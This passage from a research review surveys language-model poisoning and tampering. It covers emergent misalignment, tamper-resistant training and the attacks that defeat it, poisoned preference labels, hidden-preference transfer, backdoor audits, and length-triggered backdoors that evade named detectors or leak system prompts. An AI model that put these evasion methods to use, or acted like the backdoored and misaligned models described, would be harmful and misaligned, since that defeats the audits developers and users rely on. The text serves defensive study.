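The effect also appears in newer models and with training data other than code. *Persona-Model Collapse* reports lower alignment scores in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models after training on insecure code. The bigger Qwen model has 397 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 30 answers to each of eight questions. Other teams have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice or on examples of cheating on tasks, according to a short survey in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026).

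#### Explanations

The same survey describes studies that found "persona features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to a kind of character, and showed that these patterns help cause the misbehaviour. On this account, training on insecure code strengthens a malicious character that the model could already imitate, and the model then adopts that character when answering other questions. This would fit the security-class control, because a helpful teacher has good reason to write the same code.

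Another explanation is that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that misbehaving generally is a more stable and efficient solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer some support. They varied the learning schedule in search of a narrower solution, but found no strong case in which the model fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

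They also found that misalignment varied across questions. The model's internal activity on a question before narrow training partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Both explanations are compatible with this, since a model's existing associations could determine which character it adopts and where the general solution applies. Developers cannot yet use either explanation to predict which datasets are dangerous. In a survey registered before the results were known, experts failed to anticipate the effect.

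*Innocuous-Seeming Data* also cites Minder and colleagues (2026), who argue that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and that researchers should mix in harmless data. This is a fair criticism of claims about how developers' own models might go wrong. It applies less to fine-tuning after alignment, because an attacker, or an honest customer who needs a model for one job, can make the dataset as narrow as they like.

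### Training a model to resist tampering

If a model's weights are open, any protection has to be in the model before release. Researchers call later changes to its weights or internal activity "tampering", and some have tried to train models that resist it.

The best-known method is TAR, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard and then repeats four steps:

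1. Copy the current model and attack the copy with 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning.
2. Measure how much of the safeguard has survived in the copy.
3. Adjust the original model so that the safeguard would survive better.
4. In the same adjustment, keep the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

In symbols, the developer minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

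where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attack succeeds, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the model loses useful abilities, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ turned out to be important. When Tamirisa and colleagues simply tried to raise the attacker's loss, the model learned to block only the first few steps of an attack. Rewarding uncertainty about the dangerous text worked along the whole attack.

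"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The main test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Random guessing on WMDP gets 25% of the answers right.

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Four other methods, after attack |
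|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3–66.0% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3–47.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3–42.2% |

The protection lowered scores on questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After five kinds of attack, its average ASR was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

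The figures after attack are averages over 26 attacks, but a real attacker would keep whichever attack worked best. A biosecurity average of 35% could result from five attacks that fully restored accuracy and 21 that left it near the level of guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that resistance varied when the attacker used learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks or trained only a small set of added weights.

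#### What outside tests found

Other teams soon found such gaps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined several methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and warned against relying on them too heavily. They recommend that developers limit their claims to a well-defined attacker. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), that study and another independent test both found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

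In *TamperBench*, the broadest comparison, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 open models kept refusing harmful requests under nine kinds of tampering. For each attack on each model, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, an attack can produce a model that complies with everything but knows little. Qwen3-8B's accuracy, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% under one unrestricted attack.

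Answers were scored for harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR scored 0.12 lower than the ordinary version, but before any attack it answered only 18% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Fine-tuning on harmless data still raised harmfulness, as it had in 2023. In a smaller test, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion.

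*TamperBench* measures refusals, so it doesn't directly re-test TAR's better result on dangerous knowledge, but it does show how much a defence's success depends on the strength of the attack. When Hossain and colleagues tried a weak attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, a defence called Booster, with carefully tuned settings, lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every model defended with Booster or a version of TAR had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82.

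The weak attack resembles fine-tuning by a customer whose mostly ordinary dataset contains a few harmful examples. An attacker with open weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps or include harmless data, and can retry with other settings after each failure. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier review that found the same gap across the field. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

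An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests TAR and another defence, SEAM, against attacks that involve no further training, which neither defence's threat model covers. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own machines can often alter its prompts or internal activity with fewer resources than altering its weights would take.

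Developers seldom report running such tests before releasing a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have undergone adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Safety training usually suppresses knowledge that a model already has, and fine-tuning can bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to stop the model from learning it. Their stricter filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents. A milder version used a classifier to put harmless ones back in the last part of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

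They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models did much worse on WMDP's biology questions but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the safeguards added after pretraining.

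In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would add little to the cost. They expect finding good data to be harder, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That would be less of an obstacle for a state or a well-funded group than for an individual.

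The result also comes from attacks designed by the models' own developers, who describe their tests as giving only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. TAR's early results also looked strong until other teams chose the attacks. The models were small, had not been trained as chatbots, and answered mostly multiple-choice questions.

Another weakness of filtering is that a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

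Filtering doesn't seem to protect refusals either. Other researchers trained models on data without toxic and harmful text, and those models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply with a harmful request. A filtered model could therefore lose its refusals after ten examples, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and still be unable to give competent help on the subjects filtered out of its training data.

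## Defences: filtering data, robust training and auditing the finished model

A developer whose data has been poisoned still controls the training, unlike one whose released model is downloaded and fine-tuned by an attacker. The developer can filter the data before training, change how the model learns from it, and audit the finished model. Most published defences stop the attack they were designed for, so the more important test is whether they also stop an attacker who knows about the defence.

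### Tracking where the data came from

The tamper-proof record of training data that Forethought recommends could help developers repair a poisoned model as well as detect the poisoning. If the record showed when each batch entered training, the developer could restart from a checkpoint saved before the poisoned data entered, instead of from scratch.

Checking training data against a record of what was approved protects against people, such as hackers or employees, who slip in unapproved data. It does little against an approved supplier who poisons the data, because that data matches the record.

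Forethought also raises the possibility of an attack through data created partway through training. An attacker who could see the half-trained weights might search for harmless-looking text that would push them in a chosen direction. Forethought reports no experiment on this, but suggests that companies trace and vet the source of such data before adding it.

### Splitting and checking the annotators' work

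Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person choose the prompts and another rank the answers, and simple arithmetic shows why this should help against a trigger.

Poisoning is harder when a randomly chosen annotator, rather than the prompt's writer, ranks the answers. Suppose 5% of annotators are malicious and add the trigger to every prompt they write. If they also rank the answers to those prompts, nearly every label on a triggered prompt is false. With random assignment, honest annotators supply 95% of those labels. If they prefer the harmless answer 90% of the time, 86% of the labels favour it, and the reward model learns to score it higher. The attackers would have to make up about half the workforce to reverse this.

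Attackers could respond by flipping labels only on prompts that happen to contain a common word, as RankPoison did, but that attack was weaker and needed many more labels. Splitting the jobs also doesn't protect against a constant bias, or against a publisher who controls the whole dataset.

A developer can also have a second person label some of the pairs. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so an honest annotator would disagree with a colleague on about 27% of pairs. An annotator who flipped every label would disagree on about 73%, and double-checking 20 pairs would usually expose them. Someone who flipped only one label in ten would disagree on about 32%, and the developer might need several hundred checks to notice.

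To avoid being caught by double-checking, malicious annotators may flip only a few of their labels, but the attacker then needs more annotators. If each flips only a tenth of their labels, half of the workforce has to take part to poison 5% of the dataset. Double-checking can therefore make an attack much harder even if it never identifies anyone. It fails when the labels are correct, as they are when an attacker alters images or puts a bias into the better answers.

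### Why harmful text is not a sign of poison

Automatic filters are cheaper than a second annotator, and the obvious filter is one that removes harmful text. This can work for SFT, since there is little reason for a clean set of demonstrations to include an answer that helps with a harmful request.

Filtering out harmful text doesn't work for preference pairs. Safety datasets contain harmful requests on purpose, and many unpoisoned pairs include a harmful answer marked as worse so that the model learns what to avoid. Poisoning a pair by flipping its label leaves the text unchanged. A filter that removed every pair with a harmful answer would remove much of the safety training data along with the poisoned pairs.

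The filter could instead compare each label with a trusted reward model's ranking of the two answers. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the clean reward models' rankings matched human annotators' choices on roughly 74% of pairs. If a developer with 5% poisoned data dropped every pair where such a model's ranking contradicted the label, this would, by calculation, remove 74% of the poisoned pairs and 26% of the honest ones, lowering the poisoning rate to 1.8%.

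That might be enough to stop an attack that needs 5%, but the filter also discards more than a quarter of the data. Only about one in eight of the discarded pairs is poisoned. The rest have honest labels that the trusted model got wrong, and it could have learned most from those pairs. An attacker who knew about the filter could flip pairs whose answers the reward model scores almost equally, although those flips would also do less damage.

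### Poison that leaves no visible sign

In some attacks, the poisoned text looks harmless even to someone who knows what the attacker wants, so a filter that looks for suspicious meaning won't catch it. Cloud and colleagues reported an effect of this kind in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers and deleted any output that contained anything but numbers. A second model, the student, trained on the remaining outputs and sometimes picked up the teacher's preference.

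The effect is fragile, however. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared in open models when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small added set. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 50% of answers, up from 9%, but in only 13% when the researchers left out the system prompt at test time. Cloud and colleagues also trained GPT models through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method, so training only a small added set of weights may not explain those results.

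#### Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning also generally fails when the teacher and student are different kinds of model, which limits its use to an attacker. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) modified it in *Phantom Transfer* to work between different kinds of model and with ordinary instructions. They instructed a teacher model to be concise and to love a chosen target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it answer the 52,000 prompts in the Alpaca dataset. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 text patterns or that GPT-5.1-mini rated as even slightly favourable to the target.

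The remaining data looked like short, ordinary answers. The researchers trained other models on it and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite things. Models trained on a clean version of the data almost never named the target. The table shows how often two models named it after training on poisoned answers from Gemma-3, under different defences. Random removal, which drops 10% of the examples, is the control.

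| Target | GPT-4.1, random removal | GPT-4.1, informed judge | GPT-4.1, paraphrasing | GPT-4.1 mini, random removal | GPT-4.1 mini, informed judge | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

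When GPT-5.1-mini judged the data with a full description of the attack and its target, it removed only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A judge that didn't know about the attack flagged 7.8% of clean examples, so neither judge offers a useful way to separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

The judge's failure is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the attackers had already used the same model to remove everything it could spot. But a real attacker could do this too, and the result shows that a filter offers little protection when an attacker can test poisoned data on it first.

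Paraphrasing is a fairer test because it changes every answer. It cut GPT-4.1 mini's mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, which is more than the marginal effect Draganov and colleagues describe. It still didn't reliably stop the attack, and the same model's mentions of the United Kingdom went up. With only 50 questions per test, some of these differences may be due to chance.

A classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison, which no real defender would have, chose correctly among five classes only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini but not the other three.

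The same kinds of filter do catch ordinary poison. Two of them found every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset that uses an odd trigger word, and an informed judge found every example in reconstructions of two attacks that hide messages in harmless-looking answers. Filtering is still worth doing because it forces an attacker to use subtler methods.

In the main Phantom Transfer experiments, Draganov and colleagues poisoned every example in the dataset. When they mixed in clean data, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not the number. Souly and colleagues had found the opposite for backdoors, but Phantom Transfer instils a constant preference, which clean data counteracts. The attack therefore suits someone who publishes a whole dataset, not one annotator among many. Draganov and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether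 preference pairs can carry the same hidden signal.

Filters may miss poisoned data partly because they judge examples one at a time. *TraceGuard* (2026), which concerns datasets of images and captions, argues that most filters work this way, even though poison works through the combined effect of many examples. Each poisoned example can look normal while the whole set pushes the model in one direction.

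### Training that tolerates false labels

If some poison will get through, a developer can try to make training less sensitive to it. One family of robust preference losses assumes that a known fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong at random, and subtracts their expected effect:

$$L_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $\ell(a,b)$ is the ordinary loss for a pair in which $a$ is marked as better than $b$. If a share $q$ of the labels on a pair favour the harmless answer, training with this loss acts as though the share were

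$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This works for random errors. Suppose 90% of honest annotators prefer the harmless answer and 5% of all labels are flipped at random. The recorded share falls to 86%, and the formula with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ restores it to 90%.

Now suppose an attacker flips the same number of labels, all on prompts with a trigger. Only 10% of the labels on those prompts favour the harmless answer, and the formula lowers this to 5.6%. The reward model's best margin on these prompts falls from −2.2 with the ordinary loss to −2.8 with the robust loss, so the correction strengthens the backdoor. The robust loss is designed for errors that are equally common everywhere, but the attacker has put them all on the triggered prompts, where false labels are the majority.

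Other methods give less weight to pairs that look mislabelled, usually those with a high loss. A pair containing a trigger may look mislabelled early in training, but its loss is low once the model has learned to associate the trigger with the false label. An attacker who doesn't use a trigger can flip the labels of pairs whose two responses are almost equally good, which barely raises the loss. RankPoison tends to choose such pairs, which is probably why removing high-loss pairs didn't stop it. Good results on randomly flipped labels, like those *CompassDPO* reports, are therefore weak evidence that a method protects against an attacker.

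The robust version of DPO by Yang, Xu and Lai assumes an attacker and limits the influence of the most damaging pairs, so the attacker should gain less by choosing carefully which pairs to poison. The likely drawback is that these pairs are also the most informative when their labels are honest, since the model learns more from a clearly good answer beside a clearly bad one than from a near-tie.

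### More clean training

A developer can also keep training on trusted data and hope that the planted behaviour fades. This doesn't require guessing which labels are false, but the experiments on poisoned pretraining and SFT data suggest that it works best when the new data directly opposes the behaviour.

A newer backdoor suggests the same. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reveal its system prompt whenever the input exceeded a certain number of tokens. They then fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, and the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles almost exactly as well as one that had never had a backdoor (91.55% compared with 91.68%), so a customer who checked only the new task would have seen nothing wrong.

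### Repairing the reward model and the policy together

A faulty reward model can undo attempts to fix the policy, because any further reinforcement learning will reward the same bad answers again. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, therefore search for faults in both models and repair both. Their method has four steps:

1. A helper model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a plausible harmful request, and writes one harmful and one safe answer to it.
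2. The policy answers the request, and a judge model rates that answer. Separately, the reward model scores the two prepared answers.
3. The search reuses ingredients that exposed a fault, along with related ones.
4. The developer fine-tunes the reward model on the cases it got wrong, and only then trains the policy against the repaired reward model.

The worst cases occur when the policy gives a harmful answer and the reward model scores it highly, because nothing in the pipeline would then correct the mistake.

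Liang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. Their search supplied 4,000 examples for the two-stage repair. They compared the result with the same repair using 10,800 pairs from a general safety dataset.

| | Before repair | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, RedTeam | 28% | 67% | 96% |
| Safe answers, StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
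| Safe answers, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 7% | 9% | 10% |

Repairing the reward model seems to matter. A policy trained on 3,000 prompts from ARES, with no repair to the reward model, gave safe answers to 86% of HarmBench requests. The full method, which also repairs the reward model, reached 91% with 2,000 examples.

However, Liang and colleagues tested the method on weaknesses the models already had, not on planted ones. It could plausibly help against poison without a trigger, such as flipped labels on a single topic, because it searches topics systematically and would show that the reward model had become unreliable on one of them. It is much less likely to find a rare trigger, because the helper model writes coherent requests in ordinary language, while many triggers look like strange strings added to a prompt. The researchers say the method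 isn't designed for attacks that append such strings.

After the repair, a second search found faults in 4.3% of its attempts, down from 63.5%. This is a large improvement, but the second search was the same kind as the first, so the result is weak evidence about faults that the first search could not find.

### A contest to find planted triggers

If training hasn't removed a backdoor, an audit of the finished model is the last chance to find it before release. A public contest in 2024 tested how well people could find backdoors planted through RLHF. The organisers, Rando, Croce and colleagues, used Rando and Tramèr's attack to poison five copies of LLaMA-2 7B, each with a different trigger (*Competition Report*, 2024).

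Entrants received the five models, a clean reward model and 42,000 examples from the harmlessness dataset. For each model, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the model's answers as harmful as possible when added to any request. An entry's score was the sum of the average rewards for the five models, so lower was better. There were 12 valid entries.

| | Score | Share of the planted triggers' effect |
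|---|---|---|
| No added string | 12.0 | 0% |
| Third place | −20.4 | 65% |
| Second place | −29.7 | 84% |
| First place | −33.4 | 91% |
| Planted triggers | −37.7 | 100% |

The second-placed entrant found one trigger exactly and all but the last character of another. Each position could hold any of about 32,000 tokens, so nobody could have done this by trying strings at random.

The top two entries took a shortcut by comparing the five models, which all came from the same base model and differed mainly in their triggers. Training changes a model's internal representation of tokens that it sees unusually often, so the entrants looked for tokens whose representation had changed in only one model. For four of the five models, this left the winning team with between 33 and 62 candidate tokens. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer auditing a single model would seldom have four others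 built from the same base model with different backdoors.

Instead of using this comparison, the third-placed team used a program that repeatedly altered and combined strings, keeping those that made harmful answers more likely. It did fairly well on four models and failed completely on the fifth. The team still had some help, because it took its sample harmful answers from another poisoned model that Rando and Tramèr had released.

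Other features of the contest made the task easier than a real audit. The organisers poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong, although about 5% is enough for the attack. They also gave hints about what the triggers looked like.

Every model in the contest had a backdoor and the entrants knew it, so the results can't show how often these methods would wrongly flag a clean model as poisoned. This is a serious problem for any method that searches for strings that produce harmful answers, because clean models have such strings too. On one model, the winning team found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. An auditor who found that string would know that the model was unsafe, but not whether anyone had poisoned it.

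### Audits without a known target

A Forethought author guesses that leading AI companies currently rely on audits of the finished model. If so, their defence against poisoned data depends largely on how well those audits work.

Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit on their poisoned models. Petri, an automated tool, has one language model question the suspect model and another judge the conversation. In direct questioning, the auditor asks the model about its favourite things. In a pre-fill audit, the auditor writes the first few words of an answer, such as a statement about loyalty, and lets the model finish it. They took this last method from Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

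Petri hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one, and the pre-fill audits gave mixed results. With direct questioning, the judge flagged a problem in every test of a model with a constant preference, but also in 30% of the tests of the clean model. If one model in a hundred were poisoned and these rates held, only about 3% of the flagged models would be poisoned.

The researchers then made a version of the model that favoured Catholicism only when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Direct questioning and pre-fill audits both did substantially worse on this version, which is unsurprising because it behaves normally unless the auditor thinks to mention Reagan.

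### Looking inside the model

A backdoor has to be in the weights even when the model is behaving well, so some researchers study the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave one year and secure code when it gave another.

Kumar ran the same prompts through the model before and after this training and subtracted one set of internal activity from the other. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then split the differences into thousands of features, each meant to respond to one kind of input. The best feature responded to 25% of the 500 prompts with the trigger and to none of the 2,000 without it.

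The feature caught 25% of the triggered prompts, the most that Kumar's threshold allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 prompts, so it could catch at most 125 of the 500 triggered prompts. A lower threshold might have caught more, but possibly with some false alarms.

The zero false alarms are less reassuring than they look, because Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best of at least 3,840 features. A defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have those labels, and so wouldn't know which feature to watch. The method also requires a copy of the model from before the poisoning. A developer who fine-tunes a trusted model has one, but the customer of a dishonest supplier doesn't. The experiment shows that a strong backdoor can leave a clear internal trace, but it used a single small model and poisoned 40% of the training data, so it doesn't show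 that an auditor could find a subtle one. Forethought lists it as an open question whether such methods can reliably detect a password-activated loyalty without the password.

Monitoring the answers is simpler and needs no access to the weights. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's answers with its usual ones and flagged those with an unusual meaning. They report catching 85% of the triggered answers with no false alarms. However, they tested only 20 clean answers, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. They also tuned the thresholds to get the best score, and their published counts of correct and incorrect decisions contradict the 85%. The planted behaviour was a hostile sentence in reply to questions about subjects like photosynthesis, which is far easier to notice than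 a small flaw in code.

Both methods detect a backdoor only while someone is using it. They could protect a deployed model by stopping an attack in progress, but before release they help only if the auditors happen to enter the trigger.

### Triggers that are not words

Many defences rely on the trigger being a suspicious piece of text, but the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* are triggered by the length of the input. A language model has information about each token's position, so it can learn to behave differently once an input passes a certain length.

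In their basic tests, Wen and colleagues trained four open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters to give a fixed wrong answer to inputs of the chosen length. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time. A clean model gave the same answer 25% of the time, because it was one of four options. In a separate test, 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%.

They then tried three existing defences:

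- ONION deletes words that seem out of place. At its strictest setting, it lowered the success rate from 100% to 90.5%, but only because the deletions made some inputs too short to set off the backdoor.
- BAIT searches for outputs that the model is suspiciously ready to produce. It flagged none of the clean models and none of the backdoored ones.
- STRIP mixes other text into the input and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant. This added about 60 tokens, so for a backdoor that started at 90 tokens, it worked on inputs of 65 to 70 tokens but gave almost no signal on inputs of 25 to 34.

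STRIP's partial success was accidental. An attacker could evade detection by choosing a range of lengths so narrow that the text STRIP adds would make the input too long.

Using input length as the trigger has a disadvantage for the attacker, because honest data also contains long inputs, whose correct labels counteract the backdoor. Even with 100 correctly labelled examples of the triggering length in the training data, though, a backdoor triggered by one exact length still worked 78% of the time, and one triggered by any input above a minimum length worked 95% of the time.

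Ordinary users can also set off a length trigger without knowing it. In one test, the model was supposed to send the conversation to an outside address once the conversation was long enough. It tried to do so, with the correct text, in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens and 75% of those above 700, although only 32 conversations were that long. Auditors could therefore find this backdoor by chance in long conversations, but would miss it with a large set of short test questions.

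A defender who suspected the length-triggered backdoor built by Wen and colleagues could ask the same question at several lengths and look for a sudden change in the answers. But the defender would have to think of testing length, and other properties of a prompt may also work as triggers. The researchers also built a version that requires both a particular word and a minimum length, so a tester who guessed the right word but tried it in a short prompt would see a normal answer.
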